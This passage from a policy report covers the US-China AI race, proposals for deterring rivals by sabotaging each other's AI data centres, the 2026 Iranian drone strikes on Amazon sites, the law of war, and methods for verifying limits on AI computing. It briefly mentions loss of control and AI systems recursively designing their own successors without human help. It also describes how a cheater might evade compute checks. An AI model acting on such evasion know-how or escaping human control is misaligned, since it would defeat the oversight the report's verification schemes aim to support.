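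A repeated version of the game adds commercial income back. If each round has a 10% chance of producing AGI and c is 30, restraint breaks down once accelerating earns a country more than about 1.6 extra units per round. A commercial boom could therefore undo restraint that both governments wanted. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the countries in their model have the same information and the same view of the risks, which may not be true of real governments.

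*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a second RAND paper, is more pessimistic. It finds that cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but that the two countries end up sabotaging each other. Root finds that repeated play makes this worse, whereas Abraham and colleagues find that repeated play can support cooperation. Root finds room for cooperation only after adding shared dangers such as misuse and loss of control. If both countries are sabotaging each other, a better view of the rival's sites would mostly help them carry out the sabotage.

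*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) addresses the question most directly. In the model, states differ in research capability, and each chooses how much performance to give up for safety. The winner deploys the technology, and if it fails, the disaster affects everyone. The paper compares the case where each state knows only its own capability with the case where both capabilities are public.

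When public information shows states that they are far apart, they compete less, since cutting corners would hardly change who wins, but when they learn they are close, they cut safety drastically. On balance, public information makes the race safer unless the race is very decisive, meaning that a small lead in performance almost guarantees victory. In the extreme case, the leader's chance of avoiding a disaster equals its lead divided by the enmity between the states, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 0.9, a leader with a lead of 0.9 is certain to avoid a disaster, while one with a lead of 0.09 has only a 10% chance.

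For the United States and China, the answer depends on whether the gap that matters is in computing or between their best models. The computing gap is wide, as at Horinger, so on this theory the satellite images should calm both sides. The gap between their best models may be much narrower, and each side can test many of the other's models directly.

The evidence is mixed on whether a state far behind will relax. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that a weak laggard doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. But in the experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. They were playing a simplified game, so the result is weak evidence about governments, but it does show that people don't always relax when they are behind.

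### Kreps on ambiguity, Brundage on speed

Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage take opposite sides in Kreps and colleagues. Kreps, a political scientist, thinks the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when states don't know what their rivals can do or where their red lines are. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty led to repeated crises between the superpowers. She argues that a faster race would shorten this period if governments could follow each other's progress through published tests and how much computing each side used. AGI itself might then help leaders predict how a rival would react to a blockade or sanctions.

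Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, thinks speed is the danger. Companies used to hold a finished model back for months, but by 2025 outside testers often had only days or weeks to examine one. The leading companies wrote in their policies that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did. Between states, Brundage fears that automated systems could escalate a clash before anyone can intervene, and that a government could strike first because it thinks it has only weeks left. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

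Kreps and Brundage disagree partly because they expected different timelines. Kreps expected full AGI in 15 to 30 years, so she worried about a long period of confusion. Brundage expected computers to do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. Progress since they wrote has been much closer to Brundage's forecast, so hasty decisions are now more of a concern and prolonged confusion is less of one.

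Kreps and Brundage also disagree about whether a race can be open. Kreps's argument requires a race that is both fast and transparent, but she admits that a state hoping for a temporary advantage has reason to hide its progress. Visible clusters help her case a little, because they give each side a rough idea of the other's computing power whether or not its government cooperates, but they don't reveal red lines or intentions. Brundage also wants states to track computing, as part of a system of agreed standards and inspections, but doubts that external signs can show whether it is being used for civilian or military purposes. Large clusters also take a year or more to build, while Brundage thinks the strategic situation could change within weeks, so a state reassured by images of them might still miss such a rapid change.

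### A visible American lead

The missile gap suggests that the American lead might not reassure Washington. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the United States had about 40 long-range missiles when its intelligence found out in 1961 that the Soviet Union was behind, and more than 1,000 by 1965. They use the case to show how a false belief in being behind can drive a buildup, yet most of the buildup came after Washington knew it was ahead. Weapons programmes take years to stop, and the planners may have wanted a large force anyway, but learning that the Soviet Union was behind didn't end the construction. China's being behind is even less of a reason for American companies to stop building.

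Researchers disagree about how Beijing would respond to seeing that it is far behind. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, a state in that position should compete less. Katzke and Futerman argue that a rival is less dangerous while it still thinks it can win, so a wide lead could make a preventive attack more tempting. The conclusions differ because the loser in the first model can't attack and can still benefit if disaster is avoided, while in Katzke and Futerman's account losing could end a state's independence.

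China's published plans don't look like those of an alarmed government. They set a modest target for 2030, give economic reasons and put more money into pipes. But Chinese builders are short of chips, so even a very alarmed government might have had to settle for the same target.

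## Data centres as targets of threats and attacks

A state that learns from satellite images that it is losing the AI race could try to damage the leader's data centres instead of catching up. "Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper by three Americans, argued that great powers would threaten to do this and that the threat could help keep the peace. In 2026 Iranian drones knocked Amazon data centres in the Gulf offline, but the reasons Iran gave had little to do with the paper's theory.

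### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) set out the theory in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue partly against proposals for an American Manhattan Project for AI, which would gather the best researchers and a huge number of chips in one secure place. Such a facility would be "easily observed by satellite", they write, and China would act before the project succeeded. They expect rivals to sabotage any project that looks like a bid for sole control of superintelligence. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the nuclear balance of the Cold War.

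The argument has four premises:

1. A state that alone had superintelligence could dominate all the others, or could lose control of it and endanger everyone.
2. Rivals would see the project coming.
3. They would rather sabotage it than live with the result, and they have the means.
4. A state that expects sabotage will hold back.

Critics have disputed all four. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubt that one country would pull far enough ahead to dominate. They estimate that China was only about six months behind the United States in the years up to 2025, and they think it could probably steal an American model. A state without superintelligence might still be able to protect its nuclear weapons. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects progress to come in many small steps and to reach some fields long before others.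 Even a brilliant machine's discoveries would need years of validation and manufacturing.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a lead of a few months could suddenly become enormous through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their own successors without human help. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* likewise holds that the threat depends on the size of the gap, so China would have little to fear if its AI stayed nearly as good as America's. Leaders' beliefs are what matter for now, and Mazarr says that most reports on Chinese official thinking describe a gradual competition with no approaching moment of defeat. If that is right, Beijing doesn't currently accept the premise on which the rest of the theory depends.

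### What a rival would see

Jason Ross Arnold makes the fullest case against the second premise in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). He imagines American analysts who see China stockpiling advanced chips for a nationwide cloud computing service and wrongly conclude that it is racing for superintelligence, which leads Washington to start a sabotage campaign. The opposite mistake is just as easy, because a Chinese laboratory might invent a much better model design, which cameras wouldn't reveal, and win the race before anyone noticed.

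Arnold argues that chips and data centres are poor measures of AI progress, because better algorithms and more efficient use of data can matter as much. He cites DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which needed much less hardware than its American competitors and surprised officials in two administrations. A breakthrough might also come faster than intelligence agencies can report it, or from a laboratory whose work is spread over many sites. Closer spying would help, but the country being spied on can't easily tell whether a spy is monitoring its progress or stealing its methods.

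Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated part of this problem and want states to learn to tell a dangerous project from ordinary use, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only serves consumers. Arnold doubts that either government could do so accurately and in time. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that bad intelligence would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right that the errors would happen anyway, but a government that has announced it will sabotage threatening projects is under more pressure to act on a mistaken report than one that has not.

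Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the theory's clearest red line at a recursion, when a huge number of AI systems are engineering the next generation on their own. Satellites can identify sites with enough computing power for a recursion, but a growing number of commercial campuses have that much. To learn whether a recursion was under way at one of them, a rival would need a spy, a hacker or permission to inspect it.

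### Whether sabotage would work

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of increasingly serious measures. States would begin by spying on a project and might then covertly sabotage it so that the finished model performed worse than its developers expected. The next steps are open cyberattacks on a data centre or its power supply, then physical attacks on the site, and finally wider hostilities. They think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. Hendrycks and Khoja add that most laboratories have lax security, that a powerful state could delay supplies of the best chips for months or years, and that giant data centres give off too much heat to build underground easily.

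Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organisation, were among the first to object. They pointed out that each country has hundreds of important AI sites, and that neither side could hit them all without nuclear weapons. That is a good objection to a plan to cripple the whole industry, but it is less convincing against a plan to delay the largest training runs, because the five biggest American sites together hold about 4.9 million H100-equivalents. However, Wildeford and Delaney note that the owners of these sites could move some work elsewhere and rebuild, and that training spread over several sites would be harder to stop.

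An attacker also risks retaliation. In a 2018 nuclear policy review, the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney think that China's leaders could reasonably prefer some risk of American dominance to nuclear retaliation. They also note that governments now see training a model as normal business and firing missiles at a data centre as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as officials grasp the danger, and argue that trying to dominate the world through AI could itself count as an act of war. They add that spies and cyber commands don't need norms to change, because preparing to disrupt a rival's technology is already their job. This seems likely for the lower steps on the escalation ladder, but a state that prepares an attack may still decide not to carry it out.

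### Whether the threat would deter

According to Wildeford and Delaney, nuclear deterrence worked because a missile launch is unmistakable, everyone can see who launched it, and retaliation would almost certainly get through. Progress in AI has no comparable moment, and a state could advance in steps that are each too small to justify a war. MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, tests the proposal in *Refining MAIM* against the usual conditions for deterrence, which include a clearly communicated red line and a credible commitment to punish anyone who crosses it. MIRI concludes that MAIM doesn't meet these conditions in its current form.

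Rehman and colleagues raised a more basic problem. A state that halts its programme loses the programme, and a state whose rivals sabotage it also loses the programme. So it may as well carry on and hope that the sabotage fails. (The two outcomes aren't quite equal, because the state that carries on also wastes the money it spends in the meantime and risks a wider conflict.)

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the comparison with nuclear weapons is misleading. Under MAIM a state disables a project because it considers the project an imminent threat, not in retaliation for an attack. The United States was trying to do this to Iran's nuclear programme when they wrote. The saboteur therefore needn't be identified, and sabotage can be useful even against a rival that refuses to stop. Such a rival would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and its refusal to talk would reveal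 its plans to other states. They also defend vague red lines, noting that the United States has never specified exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down its power grid.

Anonymous sabotage could delay a project, but it works less well for bargaining because the victim would not know whose demands to meet or whether meeting them would end the attacks. A state will give up something valuable only if it believes its rivals will then leave it alone, so a deterrent threat has to include a believable promise not to attack if the state complies.

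### The advice to leave data centres exposed

Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep this balance stable by keeping each side's AI projects open to attack. They have three recommendations for data centres:

- Build them far from cities, so that an attack on one would kill few civilians and would be less likely to start a larger war.
- Don't fortify them. A rival that saw a bunker going up might attack before its owner finished it.
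- Let the other side see enough of what happens inside to distinguish a dangerous project from a commercial one.

If both governments followed this advice, large visible clusters would be stabilising. A state that puts its chips in an unprotected building in the desert reassures its rivals, because they can threaten to destroy the chips. But this works only if most of the state's computing power is in buildings like that, and an undeclared site elsewhere would undo the reassurance.

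Karl Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues, observes that making the American AI industry vulnerable enough to reassure Beijing would also be difficult, both physically and politically, because the industry is large, has many duplicate facilities and belongs mostly to private companies. Some of the protection these companies have against thieves, storms and power cuts would also help against saboteurs.

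Siting data centres in remote places such as deserts also weakens deterrence, because an attack would harm fewer civilians and would therefore be easier to order. Mueller notes that placing assets near civilians is one way to make a threat of retaliation more believable, since an attack would then be more likely to escalate.

### Denial, punishment and reassurance

Mueller sorts the ways to avert an attack into three groups, and a simple inequality shows how they differ. Suppose that p is the probability, in a rival's view, that a project is a bid for dominance, and H is the harm that a successful bid would do to the rival. Let s be the chance that an attack would stop the bid, and C the full cost of attacking, including any retaliation. The rival gains by attacking if

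s × p × H > C

| Approach | What it changes | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | Lowers s | Air defences, hardening, concealment, spare capacity | The owner pays up front, and the attacker can choose the weakest point |
| Punishment | Raises C | Threats of military retaliation | Rivals may not believe the threat, or may attack anonymously |
| Reassurance | Lowers p or H | Joint projects, openness, leaving sites vulnerable | Reputations change slowly, and states can break promises |

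With invented values of p = 10%, H = 1,000, s = 0.5 and C = 40, the left side, pHs, is 50. This exceeds C, so the rival attacks. If the owner hides part of its computing power and s falls to 0.35, the left side drops to 35 and the rival holds back. But hiding data centres also makes a state look suspicious and removes the satellite estimates that might have reassured its rival. If the rival's suspicion, p, rises from 10% to just 12%, the left side increases to 42 and the attack is worthwhile again.

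Denial fails in a different way when an attacker has little to lose, because the attacker can then accept a small chance of success. Mueller points out that some attacks on AI targets would cost very little. If C were 5 instead of 40, the owner would have to reduce s below 5% to deter an attack.

Threatening to destroy the attacker's own AI industry in return may not be enough to deter an attack. A state that is losing the race might gladly accept the loss of both programmes, so Mueller thinks the threat has to include something it values more. Each side's nuclear weapons probably deter a large open attack already. Small acts of sabotage that nobody can trace are harder to deter, although an attack small enough to hide may also do less damage.

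Reassurance matters most when the country losing the race is desperate. Mueller gives the example of Japan, which began a disastrous war in 1941 because its leaders found the alternative intolerable. He suggests that China and the United States hold talks about shared risks, and that the leading country avoid exaggerating how much AI will help its armed forces. AI companies have good commercial reasons to ignore that advice. He adds that China may not want to attack at all, since it could let the United States develop the AI first and then copy it.

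Wildeford and Delaney sketch, but don't firmly endorse, a much harsher policy. The United States could promise massive retaliation for any sabotage, harden its sites and make it difficult for China to judge its progress. This policy would preserve the chance of a decisive American victory, and they doubt that it is obviously riskier than a system of mutual sabotage with vague rules. It would also give China strong reason to assume the worst about anything it could see.

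RAND researchers have proposed two milder alternatives. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States prepare to survive the arrival of AGI, whoever builds it first. The country would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons as they appear. The strategy doesn't aim to win the race or slow anyone down. Frelinger and Mueller compare it to the changes that steadied the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. A state that expects to withstand a rival's breakthrough has less reason to attack the rival's data centres, which lowers H in the inequality. But nobody knows what weapons advanced AI will make possible, so a government can't be sure that its preparations are adequate.

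Mazarr's alternative is mutual restraint, in which the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough. So he would add better intelligence on China's programmes, enough investment to keep the United States from falling decisively behind, and a broad effort to make society more resilient, from power grids to disaster recovery. He argues that the Cold War did not become a direct war because neither side could win by striking first, whereas MAIM would make striking first a policy.

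However, to make the AI industry more resilient, he recommends "hiding, concealing and dispersing" parts of it, as well as hardening and defending them. If China did the same, the United States would know less about Chinese computing just as it was trying to learn more. Spare capacity and air defences would avoid most of this problem, because a rival could still count the buildings. Mueller similarly argues that resilience in general makes a country safer without giving it much new power to attack.

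### The war in the Gulf

On 28 February 2026, American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. Iran responded by firing drones and missiles at the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Bahrain and other Gulf states, according to Bisnow's *Iranian Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers*. Early the next day, drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE. Amazon said another drone landed near a third data centre, in Bahrain, and damaged it (Fortune, 2026).

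Amazon divides each cloud region into "availability zones", separate groups of data centres that are supposed to fail independently. The Iranian drone strikes took down two of the three zones in its UAE region on the same day. The Uptime Institute, an industry body, called this the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Kahn (2026) reported that banking and payments were among the services that stopped working. Customers who had paid for a backup in a second zone were protected against a fire or a power cut, but not necessarily against strikes on more than one zone.

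A few days later, Iranian state media said that Iran had targeted the Bahrain site because it supported the American military, according to torre.news' *Amazon's Bahrain data center targeted by Iran for support of U.S. military* (2026). Amazon described a drone landing nearby, which leaves some doubt about whether Iran targeted the site. The drone could have been aimed at the site and missed, or Iran could have later claimed that an accident was deliberate.

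On 31 March the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, published a list of 18 companies. Novara Media's *Iran Threatens to Strike Google and Other US Tech Firms* (2026) quotes its warning that from 8pm the next day they should expect "the destruction of their related units" for every assassination in Iran. The Guard said American technology and AI companies were the main element in designing and tracking assassination targets. IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* reports that the Guard also told employees to leave their workplaces and people living within a kilometre to evacuate.

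Sixteen of the companies were American and two were based in the UAE, according to w.media's *Iran threatens US tech companies, Trump says war objectives “nearing completion”*. One of the Emirati firms was G42, the builder of Stargate UAE. On 3 April an Iranian video showed that campus from above and included a threat against it. This time Iran presented the threat as retaliation for American threats against Iranian power plants.

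In June, speakers at a forum insisted that the big technology companies would not abandon the Gulf (Combs, 2026, *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region*). The companies may well have stayed, but in September six people told Reuters that the UAE was quietly revising its 5-gigawatt AI project because of the war (The Straits Times, 2026, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*). *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) reports that the country would build a network of smaller, hardened sites instead of one campus of about ten square miles near Abu Dhabi.

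On 15 September Amazon gave up on recovering some of the data. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that customers permanently lost whatever they had stored only in one of the three UAE zones. The Bahrain region, where several zones had been damaged, was still effectively offline after six months. Yet Amazon was planning to spend $220 billion on infrastructure in 2026, so the loss of a few regional sites hardly affected its total capacity. A country with hundreds of data centres can therefore absorb many acts of sabotage, even though a handful of drones can put one data centre out of use for a long time.

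By late October the UAE's attention had turned to electricity as well. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, calculates that the planned project at full size could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand. Splitting up the data halls doesn't make that supply less exposed to attack. Epoch AI's forecast of 2 million H100-equivalents by early 2028 came before news of the redesign. It now looks doubtful because the smaller hardened sites, which will also be harder to measure from orbit, will probably take longer to build.

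### Why Iran's threats are weak evidence for the theory

A preventive attacker wants to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage. Iran's stated reasons all concerned what its enemies were already doing or threatening to do, such as using Amazon's computers, tracking people for assassination and threatening power plants. Iran did not cite superintelligence or the balance of power in AI as a reason.

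Iran threatened Stargate UAE in response to threats against its own power plants. It was looking for something valuable to threaten in return, and an oil terminal or an airport might have served equally well. The campus was an obvious choice because it is worth $30 billion, has famous American partners and is easy to find. This threat resembles MAIM more than the other cases do, because Iran singled out a giant, visible AI campus before it was finished. But a government that feared what the campus would one day do would want to destroy it whether or not anyone threatened Iranian power plants.

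The list of 18 companies doesn't fit a preventive motive either. It includes JP Morgan, Boeing and General Electric but leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies most likely to build superintelligence. It also leaves out Amazon, whose buildings Iran had already hit. Iran isn't a serious competitor in advanced AI, so slowing the leaders by a few months would not have put it ahead.

The stated reasons may not be the only ones, and some Iranian planners may have worried about future American AI. Even so, these events don't show that a great power would attack a data centre out of fear of what it might produce. They are also weak evidence about China, which would risk a nuclear war by attacking one. They do confirm that large data centres are easy to find and hard to defend, as supporters of MAIM had assumed.

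Hendrycks and Khoja had used American action against Iran's nuclear programme as their model of preemption. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran in 2026, Iran retaliated against commercial data centres in neighbouring countries. This offers some support to those who worry about escalation. A state that sabotaged a rival's AI project could expect the rival to look for similarly exposed targets, perhaps on an ally's territory.

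### Data centres under the law of war

Whether an army may lawfully attack a data centre during a war depends mainly on Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. The article limits attacks to military objectives. A building qualifies only if it makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if its total or partial destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time".

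China, the UAE and Bahrain have joined the protocol. The United States, Israel and Iran have not, but the International Committee of the Red Cross regards this definition as customary law that binds every state. The United States accepts much the same definition but extends it to things that economically sustain an enemy's war effort, an extension many lawyers reject.

For a data centre with both military and civilian users, the answer depends on what the military users do there and whether they could easily do it elsewhere.

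| Situation | Effective contribution? | Definite advantage from destroying it? |
|---|---|---|
| The site processes targeting data for a current campaign | Yes, through its use | Probably, unless the work can move elsewhere within minutes |
| The armed forces have reserved halls there but not started using them | Perhaps, through its purpose | Depends on how soon they will |
| The owner serves the armed forces from other buildings | No | No |
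| The government could requisition the site one day | Not on that possibility alone | No |
| A company is training a model that might help win a later war | Doubtful | Hard to call definite |

The American military was running an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude on Amazon's cloud, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, and has not revealed whether the strikes affected it. That doesn't show that any military work was running in the three damaged buildings. The buildings might have qualified as military objectives if it was, but not if the work was running in Virginia, however much business Amazon did with the Pentagon, because the protocol's test applies to the object under attack and not to its owner. For the same reason, the list of 18 companies has little legal value as a target list. Warning employees to leave doesn't turn a civilian building into a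 military one.

Article 52(3) requires attackers to presume, in case of doubt, that a normally civilian building is not serving the military. This should matter a great deal for data centres, because outsiders can rarely tell whether the military uses them. Article 52(1) also forbids reprisals against civilian objects. If Stargate UAE was civilian, an attack on a power plant in Iran would not have made it a lawful target under the protocol. States disagree about whether the ban on reprisals binds those that never joined the protocol.

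Even when a site qualifies as a military objective, Article 51(5)(b) prohibits attacking it if the expected civilian deaths, injuries or damage would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. At a shared data centre, this harm includes damage to the civilian part of the building and probably the foreseeable effects on a hospital whose records are stored there. Lawyers are less sure how to count disruptions such as a day without card payments or food deliveries.

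Defenders also have a duty under Article 58 to avoid, as far as feasible, putting military objectives in or near densely populated areas. This is consistent with the advice of Hendrycks and colleagues to build data centres in remote places. The American plan to put commercial data halls on Army bases partly conflicts with the aim of Article 58. Those bases are mostly far from cities, but civilian customers whose files are stored next to military machines could lose them in a lawful attack.

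All these rules apply once a war has started. Attacking a data centre in peacetime, to stop what it might produce, would first require a justification for using force. Mueller notes that striking just before an enemy does may be legal, while a merely preventive war usually isn't. If governments accepted Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that a bid for dominance could count as an act of war, some attacks on data centres would fall into the first category. But the United Nations Charter treats self-defence as a response to an armed attack, and few lawyers would consider a company's construction of a large data centre to be one.

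## Checking an agreement on AI computing

The United States and China could also agree to limit their clusters and check each other's compliance. No such agreement exists, but a simple one might require both governments to declare every site with more than 1,000 H100-equivalents and to keep their total computing capacity and the size of each training run below set limits. Each side could start with satellite images and the other's declarations, then examine electricity records and chip counts, and finally ask to see what the chips are running.

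| Check | What it can show | What the host gives away | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | What a state admits to having | Locations and sizes | Ready |
| Satellite images | Whether declared sites exist, and roughly how big they are | Almost nothing new | Ready |
| Electricity records | The most computing a site can be doing | When its chips are busy | Ready if the host cooperates |
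| Chip counts | How many chips the state has, and where | Chip types and stocks | Ready by hand, not yet by remote tracking |
| Inspections | Whether the equipment matches the declaration | Layout, security and weak points | Ready if the host agrees |
| Workload checks | What the chips are computing | Possibly models, data and code | Mostly unfinished |

Researchers have worked out many of the details of how to verify an agreement on AI computing. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, list possible methods and estimate how soon each could be ready. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, look for methods that would catch a determined cheater without exposing anyone's models or data. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation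 of Artificial Superintelligence*, draft a treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals, including these three, and ask which checks would fail first if smaller clusters became dangerous.

### Declarations and satellite images

A declaration of computing sites gives the other side something to test, though it proves nothing by itself. If somebody finds a site that a state left out, the omission is itself a violation, and nobody has to prove what the chips were used for. The United States would give up little by declaring the giant American sites, since Epoch AI already publishes estimates of their size.

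Satellite images can show whether each declared site exists and whether its cooling equipment fits the declared size. They are less useful for judging whether a site near a size limit exceeds it. Estimates of IT power from cooling equipment fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. If the agreement capped each site at 500 megawatts of IT power, and errors were as likely to be high as low, a site exactly at the cap would appear to exceed 700 megawatts about one time in ten. Twenty such sites would produce an average of two false alarms at that threshold. A two-gigawatt site would be much easier to identify as over the cap.

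States can agree to make compliance easier to check. In their 1972 interim agreement on missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to use deliberate concealment to impede checks by satellite. An AI agreement could include a similar promise not to cover up cooling equipment.

Overhead images have already revealed one breach of a limit at an AI site, although the limit was on gas turbines rather than chips. According to the Federation of American Scientists, xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary turbines at Colossus in Memphis in 2024. In spring 2025, photographs from a dedicated flight over the site showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines. It won approval for 15 permanent turbines in July, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

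This case was easy to check because turbines are large and stand outdoors, and the limit was a published number. A foreign state could have kept the plane out of its airspace, although a satellite image would probably have worked as well. The company also had to answer to regulators and angry neighbours, whereas a government caught with too many data centres might deny it. Even the reassuring October image shows only that 12 turbines were at that site, not where the others had gone.

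### Electricity records and chip counts

A site that declares 50,000 H100s should need about 73 megawatts of IT power, by the arithmetic used earlier for a 100-megawatt site. If cooling and losses add 20 to 40%, the whole facility should draw between 87 and 102 megawatts. A reading of 150 megawatts would need an explanation. But the check could miss about 8,000 undeclared chips, because a site with only 20% overhead could run about 58,000 chips on 102 megawatts, which is within the expected range. Separate meters on the computers would reduce this error, if both sides trusted the meters.

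Electricity records are much less useful for finding an undeclared site. Data centres draw power steadily day and night, but so do aluminium smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an American government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of more than 10 gigawatts.

Counting chips is more direct, and Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start at once by visiting data centres, counting the chips and leaving security cameras to make sure none disappear. Inspectors could also check a chip's location remotely by timing its replies to messages from servers around the world. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes less than 10 milliseconds, the chip must be less than about 1,000 kilometres from the server. This could show that a chip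 was in Texas and not in Inner Mongolia without revealing which building it was in. However, each chip would prove its identity with a secret digital key, and anyone who extracted the key could make another machine answer in the chip's place.

Scher and Thiergart, like Koopmanschap and Barten, would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres, because very few companies can make the chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced chips, three companies make the special memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest patterns. If tracking failed, governments could stop production at those few factories. China's own chipmakers would have to accept inspectors too, or the tracking would leave out many of Huawei's chips.

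Chips that already exist are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's estimate that there are 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, 15.7 million of which it could trace to an owner. They expect investigators to trace much of the rest but leave about a million unaccounted for. In China, the low and high estimates for smuggled chips alone differ by more than a million H100-equivalents. An honest Chinese declaration would have to include chips that China isn't supposed to have under American law, so the agreement might need to begin with an amnesty.

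### Inspectors in the building

Inspectors can open cabinets and check whether the equipment matches the declaration. Most of the eight proposals also include challenge inspections, in which one side can demand to visit a suspicious site that the other has not declared. These inspections need firm deadlines. The United States had to negotiate over food aid before its team could enter the tunnels at Kumchang-ri, and a country could empty a data hall in much less time than those talks took.

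An inspection can establish how many chips are in a data hall, but not what they were used for last week. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would therefore give inspectors continuous physical access to chips at first, and replace some of that access with technical monitoring as it became reliable. Scher and Thiergart argue more generally that access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. However, physical access is also what governments will be least willing to grant.

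### Finding out what the chips are running

Under the usual approach, called compute accounting, a data centre logs every job, proves that the log is accurate, and shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a forbidden job. Training limits normally cap the total number of arithmetic operations in a run. At 40% of their peak rate in 16-bit arithmetic, 10,000 H100 chips need about 29 days, or 7 million chip-hours, to do 10^25 operations.

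Suppose an agreement banned runs of that size, and the operator of a site with 10,000 chips could account for 90% of the chips' time. The unexplained tenth would be about 720,000 chip-hours a month, far too little for a forbidden run. But over ten months the unexplained time would add up to a whole run, and ten such sites working together could reach that total in one month. Inspectors would therefore have to add up the unexplained time over many months and across all the sites in the country.

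To test the log, they could rerun a random sample of the declared jobs and compare the results. If a fraction f of the entries is false and the inspectors test n of them, the chance of finding at least one false entry is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 10% of the entries are false, 30 tests would catch the cheat about 96% of the time. If only 1% are false, it would take about 300 tests to do as well. These figures assume that a rerun always exposes a false entry, but AI chips don't always produce exactly the same output twice, and Baker and colleagues list the detection of jobs designed to fool a partial rerun as an unsolved problem. The reruns also need a cluster that both sides trust not to leak the models and data, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

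Baker and colleagues combine such methods into six layers, any one of which could, if fully developed, reveal a violation:

- **Features inside the chips** that log what each chip does. These could be the most precise, but a state would have to trust the chip's manufacturer.
- **Network taps** that record the data passing between chips and look for differences from the declared work. Engineers could add some versions to existing machines, while the strongest would need new hardware beside the chips.
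- **Sensors**, such as power meters, that measure how much work the chips have done in total, combined with reruns of samples.
- **Whistleblower programmes**, which are nearly ready but depend on someone being willing to speak.
- **Interviews with staff**, which depend on how well accomplices can lie.
- **National intelligence**, which needs no permission but produces evidence that other countries may be unable to check.

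Having several layers matters because a trick that defeats a power meter won't necessarily stop an engineer from reporting a violation. Baker and colleagues don't count satellite images among the six layers and treat them as a less robust supplement, which is reasonable for a project about what chips are computing.

Scher and Thiergart favour a simpler physical method for separating training from inference. Inspectors would divide a cluster into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and only a slow connection to the outside. A group could still answer users' questions, because sending text takes little bandwidth. Training across many groups would require exchanging updates to the whole model. For a model with 100 billion parameters at two bytes each, one full exchange is 200 gigabytes, which would take more than two days at one megabyte a second. The method doesn't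 require anyone to see the code. But researchers keep finding ways to train with less communication, and in a growing share of AI development, models generate text and learn from it, which looks more like inference.

A rule that companies must test their models before release raises the different problem of confirming that the tested model is the one in use. Some chips can run a program in a sealed area that neither side can read, and compare a digital fingerprint of the model there with that of the deployed version. Scher and Thiergart expected basic versions soon but doubted that current chips could withstand an attack by a well-funded state. They also noted that the tests are immature.

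In November 2024 they judged that the vast majority of the methods they covered needed years of research. They were more hopeful about a secure processor that would sit beside an AI chip and disable it if anyone tampered with the enclosure. They thought one version could be designed and tested in under two years. Those two years have passed, but Koopmanschap and Barten still describe the technical solutions as proposed but not finalised.

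### Where overhead imagery stops being enough

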